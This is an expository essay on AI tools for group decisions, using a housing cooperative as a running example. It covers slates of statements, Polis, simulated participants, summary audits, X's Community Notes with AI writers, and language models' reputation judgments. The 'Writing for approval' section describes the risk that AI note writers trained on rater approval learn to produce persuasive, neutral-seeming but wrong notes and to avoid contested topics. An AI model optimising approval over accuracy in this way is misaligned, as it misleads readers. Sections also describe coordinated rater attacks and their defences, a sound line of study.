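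Those five people all gave the top rating to a statement in favour of criminalising abortion in every case, and a lower rating to the statement they were matched with. But the guarantee does not entitle a minority of five in 100 to one of the five statements.

### What the night workers would get

With five statements, the cooperative's guarantee covers groups of at least 20, so the ten night workers are too few to be guaranteed a statement of their own. Suppose that each statement supports one of the three proposals, and that members rate them as in the earlier table. The first three statements might represent 20 members who want unrestricted letting, 20 supporters of quiet hours and 20 opponents of letting. Of the 40 people left, the ten night workers and the remaining ten opponents would all rate a ban at 9 or 10. No other proposal would get such high ratings from 20 of the 40, so the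 fourth statement would also support a ban. It would represent the night workers as opponents of letting, although they only want to sleep.

This slate still meets the definition. The night workers and 25 other members would all give quiet hours a 10. The guarantee requires only one of these 35 people to be matched to quiet hours, and 20 are.

With ten statements, the guarantee covers groups of ten or more, so the night workers qualify. If they would all give top marks to a statement explaining that they sleep between nine and four, at least one of them must be matched to a statement she rates as highly. But if one of them moves out and the flat stays empty, they are nine of 99, which is below the threshold of 9.9, and they lose the guarantee. The operator should choose the number of statements based on how small a group it wants to protect.

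The guarantee has other limits. Like majority rule, it counts everyone equally, however much the decision affects them. It covers only people who took part. It also gives a minority a place on the slate without requiring any concession in the decision, so the cooperative could publish the night workers' statement and then vote for unrestricted letting.

It also depends on the model's predictions of what people would like. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a check in which participants vote on both the finished slate and statements they wrote themselves. They would adopt the slate only if the votes on their own statements revealed no subgroup with a valid complaint.

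In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. In a group of *n* people, a statement of *c* words on a slate of *B* words then needs the support of *c* × *n*/*B* people. If the cooperative allows 150 words, ten members can claim 15, enough for "Allow letting, but keep the stairs quiet from nine to four, when night workers sleep." A small group can therefore have a short statement without the operator lengthening the slate.

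Giving each opinion space in proportion to its support also keeps a slate from exaggerating the size of a minority. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split.

The sequel also calculates how much the model's mistakes weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be off by one point, a group may end up with statements two points worse than it would otherwise be guaranteed. If the model's statements attract only half the support that the best possible ones would, a group must be twice as large to be guaranteed a statement, so the night workers would again need 20 members. Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It had a higher average rating than four simpler methods on every dataset, but the ratings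 came from a separate GPT-4o prompt, not from the people who had written the texts.

If the cooperative needs one statement instead of a slate, a different guarantee applies. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses the proportional veto core, which lets each group block a share of the possible statements in proportion to its size. Ten members in a hundred could block a statement if they all preferred more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to it. That would protect the night workers from the drafts they like least, but it would not get them a draft they like.

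### Maps of opinion groups

Polis, the website that Collective Constitutional AI used, keeps minority views visible by mapping participants according to how similarly they vote on one another's statements. It then places them in groups and reports which statements distinguish each group and which have support across all groups.

Suppose Polis finds two groups, one of 60 people who support letting and one of 40 others. One statement gets 62 votes, 54 from the first group and 8 from the second. Another gets only 60, but they come from 36 people in the first group and 24 in the second, a majority of each. Ranking by total votes would put the first statement on top, while Polis would highlight the second as common ground.

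The map helps a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, explains that the software never reports fewer than two groups or more than five. If the software placed the ten night workers with the thirty opponents of quiet hours, the report would describe a group that is 75 per cent against quiet hours, although all ten night workers want them.

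Polis also leaves out participants who have cast fewer than seven votes, unless they had answered every statement at some point. Each update starts from the previous grouping, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events and may not be the best fit to the final votes. The study could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported data, so members would find it hard to contest them.

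Missing votes are a wider problem for such platforms because each participant sees only a small fraction of the statements, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out. Systems often fill the gaps by assuming that people who have voted alike so far will keep doing so. If a night worker has agreed with opponents of quiet hours about litter and bicycles, the system may infer that she opposes quiet hours too. An operator can avoid this by showing everyone the statements about quiet hours.

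Operators can also protect minorities when choosing which comments to display. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) ranked comments about campus protests by qualities such as civility, but required the top comments to satisfy justified representation, which is related to the guarantee for slates but weaker. This requirement significantly improved representation without lowering the other measures of quality.

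### Reporting that a group does not agree

A mediator can also report disagreement as a result. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for policymakers in which language models play people with a stake in a decision. One module creates the characters, giving each a demographic background and a set of values. A second runs a debate in which every objection must quote the argument it attacks. A third reports each surviving position and its likely effects, judged by measures such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the characters do not converge, the report explains where they differ and why.

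However, the debate treats an unanswered objection as conceded, which is risky because the night workers could lose a point if the model playing them argues badly. The choice of cast matters even more because, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge, nothing later in the process can recover a voice that is missing from it. They also warn against treating the output as a consultation with the population. For a group of a hundred who can speak for themselves, the report's format is worth using, but the simulated cast is not.

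### Speaking for people who are absent

Simulating participants is more tempting when the real people are absent. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried simulating missing participants in a three-day assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 student delegates had volunteered rather than being drawn by lot, so most already cared about the subject, and staff and local residents were missing.

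The tool transcribed the delegates' discussion and invented three people whom their proposals might affect, each with a biography. Delegates picked one and read the objections that person would raise, points the discussion had missed, and a question for an expert panel. One delegate observed that Tony, an invented small-business owner, did care about climate change but could not afford to act on it.

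Delegates strongly agreed that the tool prompted discussion of missing perspectives. Two groups put forward questions about costs for small businesses that closely followed the tool's suggestions. But delegates rejected most of its questions, often as too general or redundant. Delegates reported more empathy after the assembly than before it for people who disagreed with them, but they had also spent the day in other discussions, and there was no comparison group. The researchers did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the characters represented them fairly.

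One delegate feared that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". This is a serious objection because simulated people are cheaper to include than real ones, and only real people can object to how the organisers portray them.

Simulations can also leave out the personal experience that made someone worth hearing. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that language models wrote on proposed US regulations with comments from real members of the public. About 60 per cent of the models' claims concerned procedure, against 16 per cent of people's, and only 0.8 per cent of the models' claims drew on personal experience, a lower share than in people's comments. A simulated night worker might well ask for a clearer complaints process, while a real one could describe being woken at eleven in the morning by suitcases and then driving an ambulance that night.

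Simulated people are therefore useful for working out whom to invite and what to ask them. The cooperative's committee could ask a model which residents might suffer from short-stay letting. If the answer includes people who sleep during the day, the committee could put notes under their doors. The committee should not record the model's answers as evidence of what those residents think.

### Auditing the text before anyone votes

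Whichever method produces the text, the operator can check what happened to minority views before the group acts on it.

**Summaries should link each sentence to its sources.** *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for an EU consultation on digital consumer protection that links every topic it extracts to the exact passage in the original submission. The same links would reveal sentences that no contribution supports. Mahajan found that only three of the six sentences in Canada's education summary had explicit support in the responses, and the other three were plausible inferences.

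Tracing catches additions but not omissions. A summary drawn entirely from the hosts' letters could pass the test. In the Canadian education summary, about 77 per cent of the key phrases matched what participants had written, but only 13 per cent of participants' key phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan regards that imbalance as incompatible with good-faith summarising. This goes too far, since six sentences could never hold participants' 2,272 key phrases, but the imbalance shows why an audit has to check the submissions against the summary as well as the summary against the submissions.

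**Coverage can be scored by group.** In a building, the operator can ask members whether a draft contains their main point. For example, the first draft might permit letting "within reasonable limits on noise", and the second might add the hours from nine to four and the reason for them.

| Members | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 60 supporters | 54 | 53 |
| 30 opponents | 21 | 22 |
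| 10 night workers | 1 | 9 |
| All 100 | 76 | 84 |

An operator who looked only at the total might publish the first draft, since three-quarters of members found their point in it. The breakdown shows that nine of the ten night workers did not. The operator should choose the groups before seeing the scores, then add any unexpected cluster of low scores as another group.

A consultation with thousands of responses needs automatic scores, and Mahajan has released an open-source tool that shows how exclusion changes from one draft to the next. Such scores can mislead, because adding the words "quiet" and "sleep" may raise a draft's similarity to the night workers' letters without adding any commitment to them. *When Models Disagree* (2026) suggests another safeguard: having several models interpret the same comments and looking more closely where they disagree. The paper tests this on 1,260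 comments about US rules on what food shops must stock.

**Dissenters should be able to check the text.** Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026) that people should be able to contest how an AI summary represents them. The operator could send the draft to the members with the lowest coverage scores, and to anyone who says their view is missing, and ask whether it includes their objection and whether a neighbour who read only this text would understand their reason for it. If either answer is no, the operator should revise the text or print the objection beside it in the member's own words.

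This check lets dissenters control how the text describes their view but doesn't let them veto the decision, and they may still resent losing. But it catches errors that don't show up in the scores. A night worker who reads the second draft might point out that it restricts guests but not cleaners, who vacuum at noon.

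## Selecting what opposing camps both find helpful

Bridging selects single items with support from people who usually disagree, even if other items have more support in total, whereas a slate gives every large enough group its own statement. The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, which Twitter, now X, began piloting in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes, usually with links to sources, on posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and everyone who sees the post also sees the notes that pass the bridging test. Meta based its own version on X's published code, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features.

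A simple majority vote would work badly because the political camp with more active raters could publish the notes it liked and block the rest.

### How the model scores a note

The system records the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with a sum:

predicted rating = average + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The average is the same for all ratings. Leniency is a rater's tendency to give higher or lower ratings than other people. The viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle, so their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system receives no information about anyone's politics. It fits all these numbers together so that the predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible, and raters who rate the same notes similarly end up near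 each other on the line.

The viewpoint term accounts for support that comes from one side, and helpfulness measures the remaining support. X publishes a note if its helpfulness reaches about 0.40, its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose the cooperative uses this system on its online noticeboard. The average is 0.2, everyone's leniency is 0, supporters of letting have a viewpoint of +0.5 and opponents −0.5. One note says that guests are good for the building. Supporters rate it 1 and opponents rate it 0, which gives two equations, with *h* for the note's helpfulness and *v* for its viewpoint:

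1 = 0.2 + h + 0.5v

0 = 0.2 + h − 0.5v

Adding the two equations gives 1 = 0.4 + 2h, so the note's helpfulness, h, is 0.3 and the note fails. A second note quotes the lease's subletting clause, and both camps rate it 1.

| Note | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests are good for the building | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | No |
| What the lease says | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |

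In this simple version, the number of raters in each camp doesn't affect the score. If 60 supporters and 30 opponents rate the first note, two-thirds of raters find it helpful, but its helpfulness score is still 0.3, as it would be with 600 supporters. The note can pass only if more than half of the opponents rate it 1. If a fifth of them did, its helpfulness would reach 0.40, but its viewpoint, at 0.8, would still be too far from the middle.

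### Waiting for more ratings

The real system also uses regularisation, a penalty that pulls every score towards zero unless there are enough ratings to hold it up. This stops three enthusiastic friends from publishing a note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that the penalty on helpfulness works like about nine extra ratings that each find the note to have zero helpfulness. If a note would score *s* without the penalty and has *k* ratings, its actual score is roughly

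s × k / (k + 9)

The note about the lease, with an *s* of 0.8, reaches 0.40 after nine ratings. A note with an *s* of 0.5 can also reach 0.40, but it needs 36 ratings. Passing the threshold therefore depends on how many people have rated a note as well as what they thought of it.

A mild endorsement can also make a note fail, which is awkward. Suppose nine members have rated the note about the lease as helpful, so that it just passes, and a tenth with a viewpoint of 0 rates it as somewhat helpful. That rating is above the average of 0.2, but the score falls to 0.39 and the note fails. Under majority rule, added support never counts against a proposal, as May's theorem requires, but in this system it can. Any scheme that averages ratings has this problem to some degree.

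Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that X had published about 12 per cent of the notes that called a post misleading and rejected about 3 per cent, while the other 85 per cent were still waiting for enough ratings from both sides. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 waiting notes that had passed every check except the helpfulness threshold, and found that a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like those they already had. But 44 per cent of the older notes in this group received no more usable ratings after their first day.

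Laprevotte's remedy is to publish a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. The measures include support and opposition from each camp, and the note must still qualify if it receives one more hostile rating. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published three-quarters of the notes that X had published, typically about an hour sooner, and 35,945 that X had not. A sample of raters judged these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule had published. The replay could not show how writers and raters would behave if they knew the rule had changed.

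### What published notes do

The notes that X publishes are often accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97 per cent of them accurate.

Published notes also reduce sharing. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a published note. They compared each of these with a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes were never published, chosen so that the two had spread in the same way until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46 per cent fewer reposts than the comparison posts. But their total reposts, counted from when they were first posted, were only 11.6 per cent lower.

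Both figures are correct, and they differ because of delay. Without a note, the average post would have had 2,234 reposts, only about 560 of them after the point when the note appeared. The note prevented 259 of those. It reduced views by less, with further views falling by 13.5 per cent and total views by 5.5 per cent. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, estimated a 61 per cent drop in sharing after a note appears, and warned that notes may come too late for the stage when posts spread fastest.

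In early 2025, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, half of the published notes appeared more than 15 hours after the post, but half appeared within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being written. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before a note is written. The lack of written notes also limits coverage. X lets users request a note on a post, but volunteers had written one for only 12.5 per cent of the posts with requests.

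The bridging rule may affect contributors as well as notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that both became less ideologically divided after X introduced bridging in March 2022, while note quality stayed the same. This is encouraging, but the programme was changing in other ways too, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that bridging was the cause.

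### AI writers, human raters

AI can help if writing is the slow part. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but that only people rate them. They argued that trust in the system depends more on who rates the notes than on who writes them. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025.

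In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how X lets AI systems write Community Notes. They run the programme at X, so this is the platform's account of its own system. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it has to pass checks on 50 trial notes, including checks for broken links and abuse. Its daily allowance of notes then depends on its hit rate, roughly the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. AI notes are labelled when volunteers rate them and go through the same scoring as human notes.

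Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes published each day rose by 86 per cent, with help from the AI writers. In June 2026 one of these, the X team's own Community Writer, wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X showed, while using only 22 per cent of volunteers' ratings. When it and someone else both proposed notes on a post, it proposed first 60 per cent of the time.

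Of the posts with a published note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people. Miller and colleagues take the first figure to mean that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Volunteers may instead have missed those posts, or they may have stopped trying because the AI usually writes a note first, a loss of motivation that Li and colleagues had warned about. The 86 per cent figure also covers human and AI notes together and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many notes people would have written without the AI.

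Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters in the political centre and on the left rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, while those on the right rated them only about 0.01 higher. X nevertheless published 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human notes, because the AI's notes usually arrived later and had fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

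AI can also combine what people have written. *Supernotes* (2024) tested notes that a model composed from several existing notes on the same post. Participants found them more helpful than the best of the originals, and X's algorithm scored them higher. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which its Grok model drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions from the first three months. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, apparently because too few volunteers took part. The collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had no other notes.

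### Writing for approval

The Habermas Machine uses predicted approval to choose among its drafts, while the Community Writer uses it at nearly every step. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, and the writer skips many of the rest. X's team trained one of its two drafting models on what raters had found helpful. Another model rejects drafts that raters are unlikely to approve, and a further model monitors incoming ratings and withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

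This saves volunteers' time, but Li and colleagues warned in their original proposal that if helpfulness ratings do not track accuracy perfectly, a model trained to raise them may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. Better models could make this worse, because they can assemble plausible evidence for almost any claim. Notes may also converge on the same bland, inoffensive style. Li and colleagues suggested rewarding models for trying new approaches as well as for predicted approval, and having AI systems argue for and against a note so that raters can see its weaknesses.

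The Community Writer has some protection against the first danger. One of its checks compares the images in a post with screenshots of the sources a note cites. Human raters also still decide, though they can only reject errors they notice. Li and Bakker's comparison and the team's figures both measure success by ratings, so neither settles the question.

Training on approval may also affect which subjects get notes. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had published 27 per cent of notes about scams and fraud but only 7 per cent of notes about elections. If the number of notes an AI writer may submit depends on the share that are published, it has a strong incentive to write about scams and avoid elections, and more generally to favour subjects on which people already agree. Miller and colleagues report that AI notes cover a broad range of topics, so AI writers have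 not abandoned contested subjects altogether.

### True notes that divide people

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes about each of four elections were less likely to be published than other notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
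| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The researchers argue that the pattern follows from the design, because a rule that requires agreement between camps will fail on the topics that divide them most, whether or not a note is true. Some of those election notes may still have been poor.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had actually gained 21,870, but an automated news feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before his. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected it, many citing the county's official results, but X published none of the 51. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the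 raters did not agree.

One of the mistaken notes was a Collaborative Note. The AI had confirmed that the screenshot of the zero was genuine without checking whether the claim was true. It later corrected itself, and the same rule that kept 51 accurate corrections from appearing publicly also blocked the mistaken version.

Defenders of bridging can reply that a correction one camp rejects may not persuade that camp anyway, and that publishing it would make the system look partisan. This reply has some merit, since notes that both sides trust are valuable. But undecided readers also lose the correction, and its absence may mislead them. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that when some false headlines carry warnings, people find the ones without warnings more believable.

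Bridging measures whether opponents accept a note, which is good evidence of truth only where neither side has a reason to resist it. Whether Pratt received votes is a question of fact, whatever the raters want. A platform that cares about such questions needs another way to answer them, such as professional fact-checkers who can attach a correction without waiting for agreement. Fact-checking and bridging can work together. In the United States, notes that cited professional fact-checks were published 21 per cent of the time, more often than average.

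The case for bridging is stronger for a rule that a group has to live by. If those who support letting and those who oppose it both reject a proposal, that is a real objection to it, because the cooperative needs both sides to cooperate.

### Disagreements that don't fit on one line

X's model places everyone on a single line. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared people's positions on that line with their political positions, estimated from which politicians they follow. They found that the line matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. In some, such as Japan and Brazil, the line partly reflected attitudes to elites as well as left and right.

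Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings and giving each rater and note a position on two lines. On ratings held back from fitting, the second line reduced the prediction error by 6 per cent, while a third reduced it by only another 0.3 per cent. The first line appears to separate left from right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it, though they did not measure trust directly.

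They then took notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. The most divisive notes got equally low helpfulness scores with two lines, so adding a second line to X's model would not get them past the present threshold, and some may simply be worse notes. With only one line, however, a note that one group values and another rejects looks like a note that nobody likes much.

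If a second line were added, designers would still have to choose whether to require agreement on both lines, which would mean fewer published notes, or on either one, which would mean more.

Another danger is that a note can pass because the people who object to it are not a camp. Suppose a note in the cooperative says that the stairs are quiet at midday. All 60 supporters of letting and all 30 opponents rate it 1, since most of them are out at work. The ten night workers all rate it 0. They have no settled view on letting, so they sit at 0 on the line. With the same average as before and no regularisation, the best fit gives the note a helpfulness of about 0.69, and it passes comfortably. If the model had a second line, with night workers at +0.5 and everyone else at −0.5, the note's helpfulness would be 0.3 and it would fail. But ten people in a hundred account for so little of the disagreement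 that a fitted model may never produce such a line. Bridging protects the main camps from each other, but a small group that belongs to neither needs some other protection, such as a place on a slate.

Small language communities may simply have too few raters. X published 7.8 per cent of Greek notes, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes, but the typical Greek note had only 19 ratings, compared with 37 for the typical note overall. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the gap disappeared after they adjusted for the number of ratings. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi also started below the overall rate, and it stayed below after the adjustment. They recommend recruiting more raters instead of lowering the threshold, because a coordinated group could take over a small community most easily.

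### Biased and hostile raters

Nobody can observe how helpful a real note truly is, so researchers have to use simulations to estimate the error rate. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true level of helpfulness, and ran X's published algorithm on 1.8 million simulated ratings.

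With honest simulated raters, the algorithm generally missed more than 40 per cent of the notes that deserved publication. It missed only 1.3 per cent in a smaller test where every rater rated every note, so much of the problem probably comes from having too few ratings. The raters' biases also affected the results. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those published were not helpful enough to deserve publication.

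Truong and colleagues then added hostile raters who marked down helpful notes from one side. These raters could suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes when they made up between 5 and 19 per cent of all raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes the honest raters chose to rate. This hardly affected notes from the other side, so the system could appear to work normally to half its users. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its decisions, but this filter stopped working once there were enough hostile raters to influence those decisions.

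These figures depend on assumptions that make the attack easier. The hostile raters could tell which notes were good enough to publish, and in the main test they marked those notes down at every opportunity. Five per cent of the 1.15 million X raters in the data that Truong and colleagues used would also be nearly 58,000 people. The simulation is better evidence of which conditions weaken the system than of how often it fails today.

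Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used real notes in *Gaming Consensus* to test how few coordinated ratings could push a note over the threshold of 0.40. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X. Of the notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7 per cent could be moved above the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings, or 7 per cent under a more cautious assumption about what the coordinated accounts could do. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as unhelpful could be moved above it with so few ratings. A low-scoring note is not necessarily false, so these percentages don't measure how many false notes could be published.

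The calculation covers only the core model, with no other safeguards and no honest raters responding to the change. On the real platform, a note that becomes visible attracts more ratings, which may bring it down again. X also has several defences:

- It looks for groups of accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and can discard those ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and makes a note wait if its score then drops too low.
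- It requires at least four ratings of "helpful" from each side of the line.
- It recalculates scores using only ratings that it requested from a sample of contributors, and blocks a note if the result differs too much from the overall score.

X added the last of these because of the research. It helps because a group that picks which notes to rate still cannot control when X asks its members for ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if each note drew on a random 1 per cent of raters, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

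Most other defences make things harder for honest users. A higher threshold would leave more good notes waiting, and stricter identity checks would keep some volunteers out. In the cooperative, nobody can create a fake resident, because the committee knows who lives in each flat. But a note on its noticeboard might get only a dozen ratings, so four real neighbours who agree to mark it down could decide the matter.

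## Scoring the reputations of members

Community Notes scores its raters as well as its notes, and excludes raters who too often disagree with the outcome. Other groups score members on how they treat each other, so that people can decide whether to trust someone they have never dealt with.

These scores work through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who are known to help others. Direct reciprocity, such as taking in a neighbour's parcel because they took in yours, needs the same two people to meet again. In a building of 100 members, the neighbour who needs a favour today is often not the one who did a favour last month, so people go by what they have heard. A reputation rule determines whether someone counts as good or bad after helping, or refusing to help, a person whose own reputation is known. Groups that differ only in this rule can end up cooperating nearly always or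 hardly at all.

### A favour that costs 1 and is worth 5

Researchers study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. One player, the donor, can give up 1 point so that another player, the recipient, gains 5. For example, waiting in for a neighbour's parcel is a small nuisance but may save them a long trip to the depot.

If two members each give one favour, losing 1, and receive one, gaining 5, both end up with 4. If neither helps, both get nothing. But in any single encounter, the donor is better off refusing. Reputation can change this, because a member who refuses saves 1 today but loses 5 later if the refusal leads the next neighbour to refuse them. With one later favour at stake, the member is better off refusing only if the chance of losing that favour is below one in five.

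Four reputation rules dominate the research. All four rate helping someone in good standing as good and refusing to help them as bad, but they differ on how to treat someone in bad standing.

| Rule | Helping a person of bad standing | Refusing a person of bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

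Suppose Viktor's neighbours have taken in his parcels for a year, but he has refused everyone who asked the same of him. He now has a bad reputation. He asks Ines, who is in good standing, to wait in for a delivery, and she says no.

Under image scoring, Ines gets a bad reputation because her score depends only on whether she helped. Omar, who does no favours for people with bad reputations, then refuses her and gets a bad reputation too. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, point out that bad reputations can spread this way until nobody has a good one, even though each person refused for a reason the others share.

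Under simple standing, Ines stays in good standing after refusing the parcel, and she would have if she had taken it. Under stern judging, she stays in good standing only because she refused, since the neighbours would have marked her down for helping a free-rider. Under shunning, she gets a bad reputation whether she takes the parcel or refuses it.

Simple standing looks like the most sensible of the four, but members who help everybody, Viktor included, lose nothing by doing so, and fewer and fewer members may therefore bother to check anyone's standing. With these payoffs and few free-riders, a free-rider does better than everyone else once fewer than a fifth of his neighbours check. Stern judging prevents this by giving members who help indiscriminately a bad reputation.

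### Which rules language models apply

An operator that asks a language model to judge such cases is using a reputation rule, even if nobody chose one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which rules models use. They wrote short scenes in which one person helps another or refuses, told the model whether it had previously considered the recipient good or bad, and asked for a one-word verdict on the donor. They produced 43,200 prompts from five templates by using names of different genders and regions and different needs, such as money or food. They gave these prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

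When the recipient had a good reputation, every model except the small Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. The models disagreed about recipients with bad reputations. Most approved of helping them but varied on whether refusing was acceptable, which put them between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Models from the same company could differ widely, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

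Details that should not matter also affected the verdicts. Nearly all the models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. The kind of need mattered more, and verdicts were less certain for a vague prompt such as "Liam needs help" than for one in which Alice needs money to eat. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts hardly varied, but those of Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied a lot. In the cooperative, Ines could keep her good reputation after refusing Viktor, while a neighbour with a foreign-sounding name loses his for doing the same.

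Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people playing the donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Each person always helped, never helped, or helped only those in good standing, and people tended to copy whoever was doing well. Everyone agreed on each person's reputation. The cooperation index, which is the probability that the donor helps in a random encounter, was about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning.

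Most of the models' own rules produced cooperation levels between 0.5 and 0.75. Small lapses could keep cooperation low. GPT-4o's verdicts, for example, looked close to the simple standing rule, but it sometimes approved of refusing to cooperate with a person in good standing.

The index measures only how often people help. Stern judging scores well partly because it punishes kindness to outcasts. If a neighbour brought Viktor soup when he was ill, she would lose her good reputation. A group might reasonably accept less cooperation to avoid living under that rule. The simulation also assumes that everyone adopts the model's judgments. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely tested whether people do this when deciding who deserves help.

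### When members hold different views of the same person

Stern judging's high score also depends on everyone agreeing about who is good. Suppose Omar thinks well of Viktor because he missed the year of refusals, while Priya thinks badly of him. Both watch Ines respond to Viktor's request and judge her by the same rule.

| Rule | If Ines helps | If Ines refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Both say good | Both say bad |
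| Simple standing | Both say good | Omar says bad, Priya says good |
| Stern judging | Omar says good, Priya says bad | Omar says bad, Priya says good |
| Shunning | Omar says good, Priya says bad | Both say bad |

Under stern judging, Omar and Priya will now disagree about Ines as well as Viktor, whatever she does. When she next deals with someone, their disagreement about her will affect how they judge that person too. Uchida and Sasaki proved that, if people miss some encounters or occasionally misjudge one, the disagreement spreads until each person's opinion of every other is as random as a coin toss. In one of their simulations, 100 players all began with good reputations, 99 per cent of them saw each encounter, and observers misjudged 1 per cent of what they saw. After 5,000 encounters, the reputations showed no pattern.

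Image scoring avoids the problem by ignoring the recipient's reputation. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) shows that reputations under image scoring develop in the same way whether people share their assessments or keep them private. In Pires and colleagues' simulation with private reputations, the rule used by Llama 3.3 70B produced almost no cooperation, although it was the best rule when reputations were shared. The rule used by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, kept cooperation at a moderate level.

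Studies differ on whether simple standing works when members' assessments of each other are private. Pires and colleagues found that only rules close to image scoring preserved even moderate cooperation. But *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) found that simple standing could maintain full cooperation among players arranged in a ring, who dealt only with those nearby. Neighbours on a staircase are perhaps more like this ring than like a crowd of strangers. Both studies found that stern judging fails when assessments are private.

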